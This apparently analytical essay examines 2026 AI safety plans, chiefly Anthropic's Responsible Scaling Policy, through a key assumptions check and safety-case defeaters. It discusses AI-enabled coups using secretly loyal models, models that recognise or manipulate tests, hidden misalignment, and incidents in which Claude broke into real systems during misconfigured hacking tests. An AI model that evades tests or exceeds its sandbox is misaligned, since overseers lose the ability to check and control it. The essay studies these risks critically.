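The six-week delay in pretraining is estimated to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, including most of the work that leads to stronger models. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days as a starting point for legislation.

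The forecasters behind these figures had badly underestimated the speed of progress only weeks earlier. Lifland also thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even ten times that would be no more than a month. A fairer objection is that Anthropic wanted the six weeks for work on alignment and security, which could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

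### What governments did in June 2026

The American government acted faster and more forcefully than the companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework and denied creating any licensing requirement |
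| 12 June | The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access |
| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 8 July | *Axios* reported that the government had approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |

The department lifted its controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank with very different politics, largely agrees.

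The interventions disproved any assumption that governments would never interfere with a leading company's models, but they lasted 18 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI. They limited who could use finished models and did not stop either company from training new ones. They also followed a warning about hacking, which governments already treat as a national security issue. A warning that a model might be deceiving its developers could get a weaker response.

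Politics may also have played a part. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The Center for American Progress sees little reason to trust the administration's motives, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. After a more alarming series of safety failures, the administration settled for a voluntary accord in September. Six companies signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes it as industry self-regulation, although it calls for outside evaluators and allows for later laws.

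A plan that relies on warnings needs someone to slow down long enough to fix the problem. In 2026 companies and governments showed that they would slow down for a few weeks, but it is still unknown whether they would do so for a year, at great cost and while rivals continued. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, a critic of the industry, doubts that companies will, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors can rely on serious government penalties.

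### Losing control without a takeover

The argument from power-seeking AI ends with misaligned systems taking control, the disaster that most worried McLean's interviewees. If catastrophe can come in other ways, even perfect alignment would not remove all the danger.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their societies without any sudden takeover. They start from the reasons why companies and governments serve ordinary people at all. People vote and choose what to buy, but companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could remove that need. Suppose every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

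1. Companies replace their workers with AI because it is cheaper, and those that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so companies earn less from serving workers and more from serving the owners of AI and one another.
3. Governments get most of their revenue from AI businesses and use AI for administration and defence, so a strike or a refusal to serve no longer worries them much.
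4. The organisations that gain from AI use it to influence public opinion and the law, which makes further replacement easier.
5. By the time most people want to reverse the change, they have too little bargaining power to do so.

No AI system disobeys its owner at any step. Better alignment could speed up the first step, because companies give more work to systems they trust.

Having aligned AI would help people respond, but it wouldn't remove the competition between companies and between countries. An honest, very capable adviser could warn voters early, and they could demand taxes on AI profits while governments still needed their support. Yet a company that understands the problem still loses business if it alone keeps its human staff, and a country that taxes AI heavily may lose investment to one that doesn't.

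Another objection is that people would still own the companies, so the result would be extreme inequality, with a few people in charge, rather than the disempowerment of humanity. That could still be a catastrophe for everyone else, though institutions could prevent it. Political scientists have long argued that rulers who live off oil have less need to listen to taxpayers, yet Norway found oil and remained a democracy. Its institutions were strong before the money arrived, which suggests that the timing of reforms matters.

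The argument also depends on AI replacing most human work, but AI had not greatly affected employment by late 2026. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a forecast about a process that has barely begun. People would have years to notice it if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster danger. Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the plotter can replace them with AI systems that always obey, there is no longer a risk that one of them will refuse.

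Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with personally loyal AI systems. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to serve his or her own interests, and those models could pass security checks before governments put them into military equipment. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

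Alignment doesn't prevent any of these, and some kinds of alignment help a person planning a coup. That person needs AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, because a misaligned system might ruin the plan.

Developers could instead train their systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the company's own managers. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties. This is a good answer if someone independent can check the training. Otherwise, whoever controls the training could remove the refusals. Competition is another safeguard, because if several companies have models of similar ability, the victims of a coup attempt could use a rival's models to defend themselves. Secret loyalties also require engineers to help or stay silent, though fewer would need to know if AI did most of the research.

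The June interventions made exclusive access a practical concern, because anyone who can hold back a dangerous model can also decide who gets it first. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, an administration could secretly count the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and give it new models before an election, while refusing the Democrats. The Center doesn't say this has happened.

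An illustration shows how much depends on the premise that misaligned AI is the main danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8% from misaligned AI, 3% from people seizing power with obedient AI and 4% from gradual disempowerment, with no overlap:

| | Misaligned AI | Seizure of power by people | Gradual disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | 8% | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Perfect alignment | 0% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
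| Perfect alignment that also makes coups easier | 0% | 5% | 4% | 9% |

Alignment is still the most valuable single improvement in this example, but a plan that addresses only alignment leaves about half the risk or more. Someone who put the first figure at 90%, as MIRI roughly does, would have much less reason to worry about the others.

The premise has been stated, but it is not settled. The International AI Safety Report treats misuse and effects on society as separate categories of risk. But plans that count progress on alignment as progress on safety in general may give the premise too little weight.

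### How long a lead lasts

Some people accept that rivals will not slow down and hope that a careful developer can stay ahead of them. Amodei relies on this premise in two ways. He wants democracies to build powerful AI before authoritarian states do, and he says a leading company has more influence on the rest of the industry. The available leads are short compared with the time that safety may need:

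| | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | At least 6 weeks |
| Lead of one American company over another, according to Amodei | Rarely more than a few months |
| American lead over Chinese models, according to Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years |
| Slowdown that Lifland thinks would make the risk very small | Many years |

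If the leading American company were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead. Even if American companies together used their whole lead over China for safety, they would at best get the lower end of the time Amodei hopes for. Amodei also proposes coordination with China, so his plan doesn't depend on the lead alone. Lifland thinks Amodei gives coordination too little weight, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, which would also require a lead.

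Open-weight models make a lead harder to use. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the models. The best ones are now Chinese, so capabilities that American companies still guard may be available for download within about a year. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A careful company can refuse to help its customers make a weapon, but its refusals protect people only until a comparable model without safeguards appears. That time can still be useful if, for example, software companies use it to fix weaknesses that the next open model could find.

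Better algorithms also help those who are behind. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a rival with a sixth of the leader's computing power could match today's leading model in a year. Rivals can also steal a model's weights or train their own models on its answers (distillation). Anthropic's delay was partly meant to make theft harder, so some of that time may help preserve its lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that American companies have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result.

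A lead could also grow if AI speeds up the leader's research. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and progresses at twice its rival's speed. After a year, it will be 21 months ahead at the rival's pace. But it gets this longer lead by automating AI research, which Amodei wants to restrict because developers might lose the ability to understand and control what they build. The company would eventually have to stop accelerating, when its advantage over competitors was greatest, and use the lead to work on safety.

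### Do rivals follow a careful leader?

Amodei expects a careful leader to change its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. The September accord offers some support, because it calls for outside evaluators, which Anthropic had already committed to admitting. But signing a voluntary document doesn't show that a company has changed what it does, and the government may have influenced the signatories more than Anthropic did.

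The history of pause commitments is less encouraging. Anthropic made one in 2023 and withdrew it less than three years later because rivals had not held back. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company second-hand as saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company can't lead this race without also making everyone go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, adds that Amodei himself says a company can set an example from second place. Another commenter's figures show what is at stake. He supposes that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and 60% of the time if a less careful rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning the race, the chance of a good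 outcome is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%

If it drops out, the chance is 60%, so it should stay in. But if its presence speeds up the whole race and lowers both figures by ten points, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 60%, and taking part gains nothing. The case for competing therefore depends on how much one more strong competitor speeds up the others, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

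The premise that a leading project can use its lead to work on safety also conflicts with the precautions against a seizure of power. A single careful project far ahead of everyone else would have the most time for safety, but its leaders would also have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Several equally strong competitors would make a coup harder, but none of them would have much time for safety.

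### Is superintelligence itself the fixation?

Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, which studies how automated systems affect people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously but argue that AGI and superintelligence get too much attention and money, while companies escape responsibility for present harms such as discrimination, poor conditions for the workers who help train AI, and the effects of data centres on local communities.

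They give three main reasons. People who talk about superintelligence often treat its arrival as inevitable, so they never ask whether to build it. Probabilities of extinction are personal judgments about something unprecedented, but they look like measurements. And if someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present harm, including violations of basic rights. Müller and Spielkamp add that this suits AI companies, which can appear responsible by funding research on distant dangers.

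The first objection fits some company leaders, such as Altman, whom they quote as confident that his company knows how to build AGI. But it poorly describes many of the people most worried about AI. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research. Both proposals would be pointless if these groups thought the outcome was inevitable.

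The third objection is correct, but many worried people don't need the argument it criticizes. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of human extinction this century amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, without counting anyone in later generations. This calculation still relies on a subjective probability, and it can't show that rights should give way to the number of lives at stake. But a person can care about a risk of this size for the same reason they care about any other danger to living people.

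A common reply to AlgorithmWatch is that societies can deal with both kinds of harm. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of the distraction claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion, but Müller and Spielkamp are mainly concerned with how foundations spend money and how lawmakers spend their time. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research.

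Some measures address both present harms and the risks from stronger systems. Independent audits, public incident reports and legal liability can expose a discriminatory system as well as a deceptive one. The attack on Hugging Face was both a present harm that a company should answer for and a warning about stronger systems. Müller and Spielkamp agree that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but think this fails when one side ranks extinction above everything else.

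Other measures do compete. A law that covers only the most expensive models does not help a job applicant whom a cheap hiring program unfairly rejects, and a legislature may pass only one AI law in a session.

Müller and Spielkamp also describe a route to disaster that they think longtermists neglect because it is hard to model. Human rights violations weaken democracy, and a society with a weakened democracy can't coordinate to deal with existential threats. Kulveit and Davidson have similar concerns, although theirs start from advanced AI rather than from rights. If this is right, institutions that protect people from today's AI systems also help defend against stronger ones, and a safety plan that leaves them out depends on a premise that few alignment researchers are trained to check.

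## A key assumptions check on one AI safety plan

A key assumptions check needs a written plan, and Anthropic has published enough of its plan for outsiders to examine. The main document is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. A companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists the company's goals and target dates.

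### What Anthropic plans to do

Anthropic tests its models and publishes a report on their risks every three to six months. Its policy has four danger thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems that people rely on for important work, and one for AI that automates research. Only the research threshold can trigger a promise to delay.

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, doubled progress would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

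Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

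The company also wants AI to do much of the work of aligning later models. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), is to "let safety research keep pace" as AI begins to build itself.

### Stated and unstated premises

This check examines the judgment that a company following this plan can keep the risk of catastrophe very low. Amodei states it in almost those words when he writes of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

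Anthropic acknowledges several weaker points in its plan. It warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its promises about competitors apply. It has revised the research threshold twice since February and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The plan also needs some premises that neither the policy nor the roadmap spells out:

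- Danger grows slowly enough for a report every three to six months. If progress doubles in speed, six months will contain a year's worth of ordinary progress. Anthropic promises an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is much riskier, but somebody has to notice first.
- AI that can fix measurable faults in a model can also fix faults that nobody knows how to measure.
- Researchers will know what to do with the time that a delay gives them.
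- The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who make the final decision, will judge the risks fairly when a delay would cost the company a great deal.
- If AI systems behave well and criminals can't misuse them, society will cope with the rest. The policy does deal with employees who might misuse the models, up to and including the chief executive, but not with gradual disempowerment.

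Mowshowitz (2026), an outside critic, identifies a more general version of the second and third assumptions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He writes that the company looks great to anyone who thinks the problems are difficult but "within the range of what Anthropic's approaches can solve".

### Scoring the premises

The next table gives illustrative scores from an imaginary reader who is fairly worried about AI and thinks the world has a 75% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe under this plan. The load is in percentage points, and the product is how much the reader would overstate that chance by taking the premise for granted.

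| Premise | Evidence | Chance it is false | Load | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can help with alignment problems that nobody can measure well | AI has beaten people on measurable ones | 50% | 30 | 15.0 |
| If a model crosses the research threshold, a long enough delay follows | One six-week delay, but the promises depend on rivals | 60% | 20 | 12.0 |
| Tests expose a dangerous model in time | Models increasingly recognise tests | 35% | 25 | 8.8 |
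| Safety results carry over to the next model | Recent models behave better, but are harder to monitor | 25% | 25 | 6.3 |
| The plan covers the main routes to catastrophe | It leaves out gradual disempowerment | 40% | 15 | 6.0 |
| Anthropic notices in time that a model has crossed the threshold | Outside reviewers think it may have missed an early warning | 30% | 15 | 4.5 |

In the first row, for example, the reader gives a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if the premise is true and 60% if it is false.

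The evidence for that premise is encouraging but covers the easier part of the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults out of a model, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the faults and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these faults partly because public benchmarks already measured them. When people have to judge the results themselves, they could miss an AI researcher's mistakes. Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

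A delay ranks second because the promises don't cover the most likely situation. If the leading American companies are still only a few months apart when Anthropic's models cross the threshold, Anthropic won't have clear evidence that no competitor is close. Neither promise will then apply unless all those competitors are also demonstrably careful.

The bottom row refers to a disagreement about models from July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The full research threshold may also be close, since Anthropic says in its roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". In November the *Financial Times* reported that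 Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

The ranking is fragile. If the reader lowered the chance that the first premise is false from 50% to 35%, its product would drop to 10.5 and the delay would come first. The products also can't be added, since they sum to more than 52 points and the total chance of catastrophe is 25%. The premises tend to fail together, so adding them would count the same catastrophes several times. For example, a model that can fool its tests can probably also fool the people who check its alignment research.

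### A sceptic's scores

Now suppose a sceptic thinks the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99%, because people would contain a misaligned system long before it could take over. This sceptic worries more about what people will do with AI:

| Premise | Chance it is false | Load | Product | Sceptic's rank | Worried reader's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan covers the main routes to catastrophe | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 5 |
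| Tests expose a dangerous model in time | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 2 | 3 |
| AI can help with alignment problems that nobody can measure well | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety results carry over to the next model | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 |
| A long enough delay follows | 80% | 0.1 | 0.08 | 5 | 2 |
| Anthropic notices in time | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 |

The sceptic is even less confident than the worried reader that a long delay will follow, but thinks it hardly matters whether one does. The premise that the plan covers the main routes to catastrophe is fifth on the worried reader's list and first on the sceptic's. Better tests are in the top three on both lists, so the two could agree to fund them while disagreeing about almost everything else. They would still disagree about how much to spend, because the sceptic's largest product, half a percentage point, is smaller than the worried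 reader's smallest.

### Signposts and actions for the top two

These are possible responses for the worried reader's first two premises:

| | AI can help with problems nobody can measure well | A long enough delay follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | AI researchers miss more than 5 of 20 faults that auditors have secretly planted in a model | Outside evaluators report that a model has crossed the threshold, and after 30 days no delay of at least 90 days has begun |
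| Shaping action | Pay people outside the company to invent tests for faults that have none | Support a law that requires every leading developer to delay at the same threshold |
| Hedging action | Keep the last model that people checked without AI's help ready to replace a newer one | Tighten security and limits on internal use of models before any of them crosses the threshold |

The planted faults must be of kinds that no public benchmark covers, or the exercise would only repeat what Chen and colleagues did. If AI researchers can find 90% of such faults, they will miss more than 5 of 20 only about 1% of the time. If they can find only 60%, they will miss more than 5 about 87% of the time. The signpost would therefore rarely give a false alarm and would usually detect a serious weakness, provided the faults are independent. However, the exercise can't test for faults that the auditors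 are unable to imagine.

Anthropic has already done some of this work. It has tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but admitted in October that it had done so "not as extensively as we had intended". In the same update it retired its alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. That left alignment, the worried reader's most important premise, as the only heading on the roadmap without a dated goal, apart from a promise to keep publishing the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

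Anthropic is better prepared for the possibility that no delay happens. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for sabotage or theft. This is a hedging action, since the records would help even if nobody slows down. The target date is close to the earliest date Anthropic thinks its models might automate research, so there is little room for the work to run late.

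The signpost for the delay comes late. By the time 30 days have passed, the model may already be speeding up research on its successor. An earlier signpost would be any leading developer failing to publish, before its models reach the threshold, how long it would wait and who could end the wait.

### When both sides looked for signposts together

Choosing a signpost is harder when people disagree about the danger itself. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project, published in 2024, worried and sceptical groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself,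 acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither side moved much towards the other. The institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by about one point.

Part of the reason is mathematical. People who reason consistently can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction, because they would already have moved. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% would go to 30% if the answer to some question is yes and to 10% if it is no. A sceptic at 0.12% would go to 0.22% or 0.02%. If both think yes and no are equally likely, the expected gap after the answer is

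0.5 × (30 − 0.22) + 0.5 × (10 − 0.02) = 19.88 points

which is exactly the gap they started with. Either answer would change their views, but on average it would not bring them closer. That requires a question whose answer they predict differently, so that one side or the other will be surprised. The two groups did not differ enough about the years before 2030 for any question to have a large effect.

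The institute found that the disagreement came mostly from different long-run expectations and partly from different views of how the world works. It found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other. Their forecasts were much closer over a thousand years, with the median sceptic giving a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as extinction or a major fall in population, and the median worried participant giving 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when the danger will arrive and how much warning people will get.

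The institute's study had only 22 participants, so it can't show how far the result generalises. The institute also asked for questions that would be answered by 2030, and the groups might have found better ones with later dates. But the result suggests that the two imaginary readers of Anthropic's plan would struggle to find a signpost that settled their argument, even if they easily agreed on one worth watching.

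### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers examine premises more formally in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The people who write or review a safety case look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and try to rule them out.

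In a 2015 report, *Eliminative Argumentation*, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein distinguish three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason why good evidence might not support the claim.

An early example for AI is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), in which Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl and colleagues show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to be a serious hacking threat. The developer works out how criminals might use the model, chooses tasks that stand in for those uses, and tests the model on them. The argument fails if the testers didn't get the model to perform at its best, or if the tasks leave out an important kind of attack. Steve Barrett and colleagues examined an argument of this type in *Assessing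 confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They found it hard to put a number on confidence in the conclusion, but thought that trying could improve the argument. They also proposed a way to choose which defeaters, or possible reasons the argument is wrong, to investigate first. The simplest defeater is that the model is no longer weak. By April 2026 Anthropic had a model with advanced hacking abilities, and no developer of such a model could honestly argue that it was too weak.

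Anthropic's own risk reports have come to look like safety cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk from misaligned models at very low but not fully negligible. The company raised this to "low" in August 2026, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims and a list of limitations that work as defeaters. They can be matched roughly as follows:

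| Claim or supporting argument | Limitation | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | They may have stronger ones than Anthropic believes | Rebutting |
| Experience with earlier models suggests that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely | Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale | Undercutting |
| Alignment tests make hidden, severe misalignment unlikely | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | Undermining |
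| Expected harm is low from misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Some forms may be more harmful and harder to find than expected | Rebutting |

Anthropic concludes that hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, each of which alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four modest arguments can together make a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability of misalignment and each argument divides the odds by three. Four independent arguments would reduce the probability to about 1%. If all four depend on the same premise, they count as one argument and reduce it only to 25%. A likely candidate for a shared premise is that models don't recognise tests. The alignment tests depend on it directly, and the good record of earlier models depends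 on it to the extent that the record comes from tests.

A safety case can also go through every formal step without anyone questioning its main premise. In 2006, shortly after a safety case for the British military's Nimrod aircraft was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A developer that already believes its models are safe could do the same.

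### Who should do the checking

The people who built a system know the most about it but also have the most reason to approve it. Anthropic's policy reflects this problem, since it requires outside review of a risk report only if a model the report covers has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, although a separate trust that helps govern the company can also demand a review.

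In practice Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires, and the reviewers have been useful. METR responded to the company's February report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and did not accept the report's reasoning or evidence as adequate support for the conclusion that the risk was very low. Since October 2026 a METR team has had access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Earlier reviewers had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing from the review.

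Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily let readers see more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

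Financial independence also doesn't guarantee a different point of view. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and most people with that knowledge come from the same research community as the company's staff. They are well placed to doubt a test result, but may be less likely to ask the imaginary sceptic's first question, whether misaligned AI should be the main worry. A better panel would include METR's staff, a sceptic about AI catastrophe, someone who studies how institutions lose power, and a security engineer from another industry. Each should write a list of premises before seeing anyone else's.

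On well-defined problems, outsiders may have no advantage. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders who had competed for prizes. The system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other, and it took one or two days, while the competitions took weeks or months. AI could also generate long lists of premises with little effort. The August risk report has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. Claude might find mistakes in the reasoning, but its opinion can't settle whether Claude is honest.

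Extra checks can give false comfort if they resemble the old ones. For a while, Anthropic ran an additional review of a sample of its training data to see whether the data fitted its published principles for Claude. The review found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. There may have been nothing more to find, or the new review may have missed the same problems as the existing ones.

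### Premises too dull to list

One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its list of threats is good enough. A critic can refute this by naming a serious threat the list omits, but failing to think of one doesn't prove the claim. Some of the premises that failed in 2026 were so ordinary that a panel might never have written them down.

One assumption was that the filters were working. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters for chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap in coverage that it had not noticed earlier. Another assumption was that tests take place in a sealed environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error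 had connected it to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of these cases by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts that the search had missed. The company found them in August while collecting files for METR, so working with an outside reviewer helped in an unplanned way. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.
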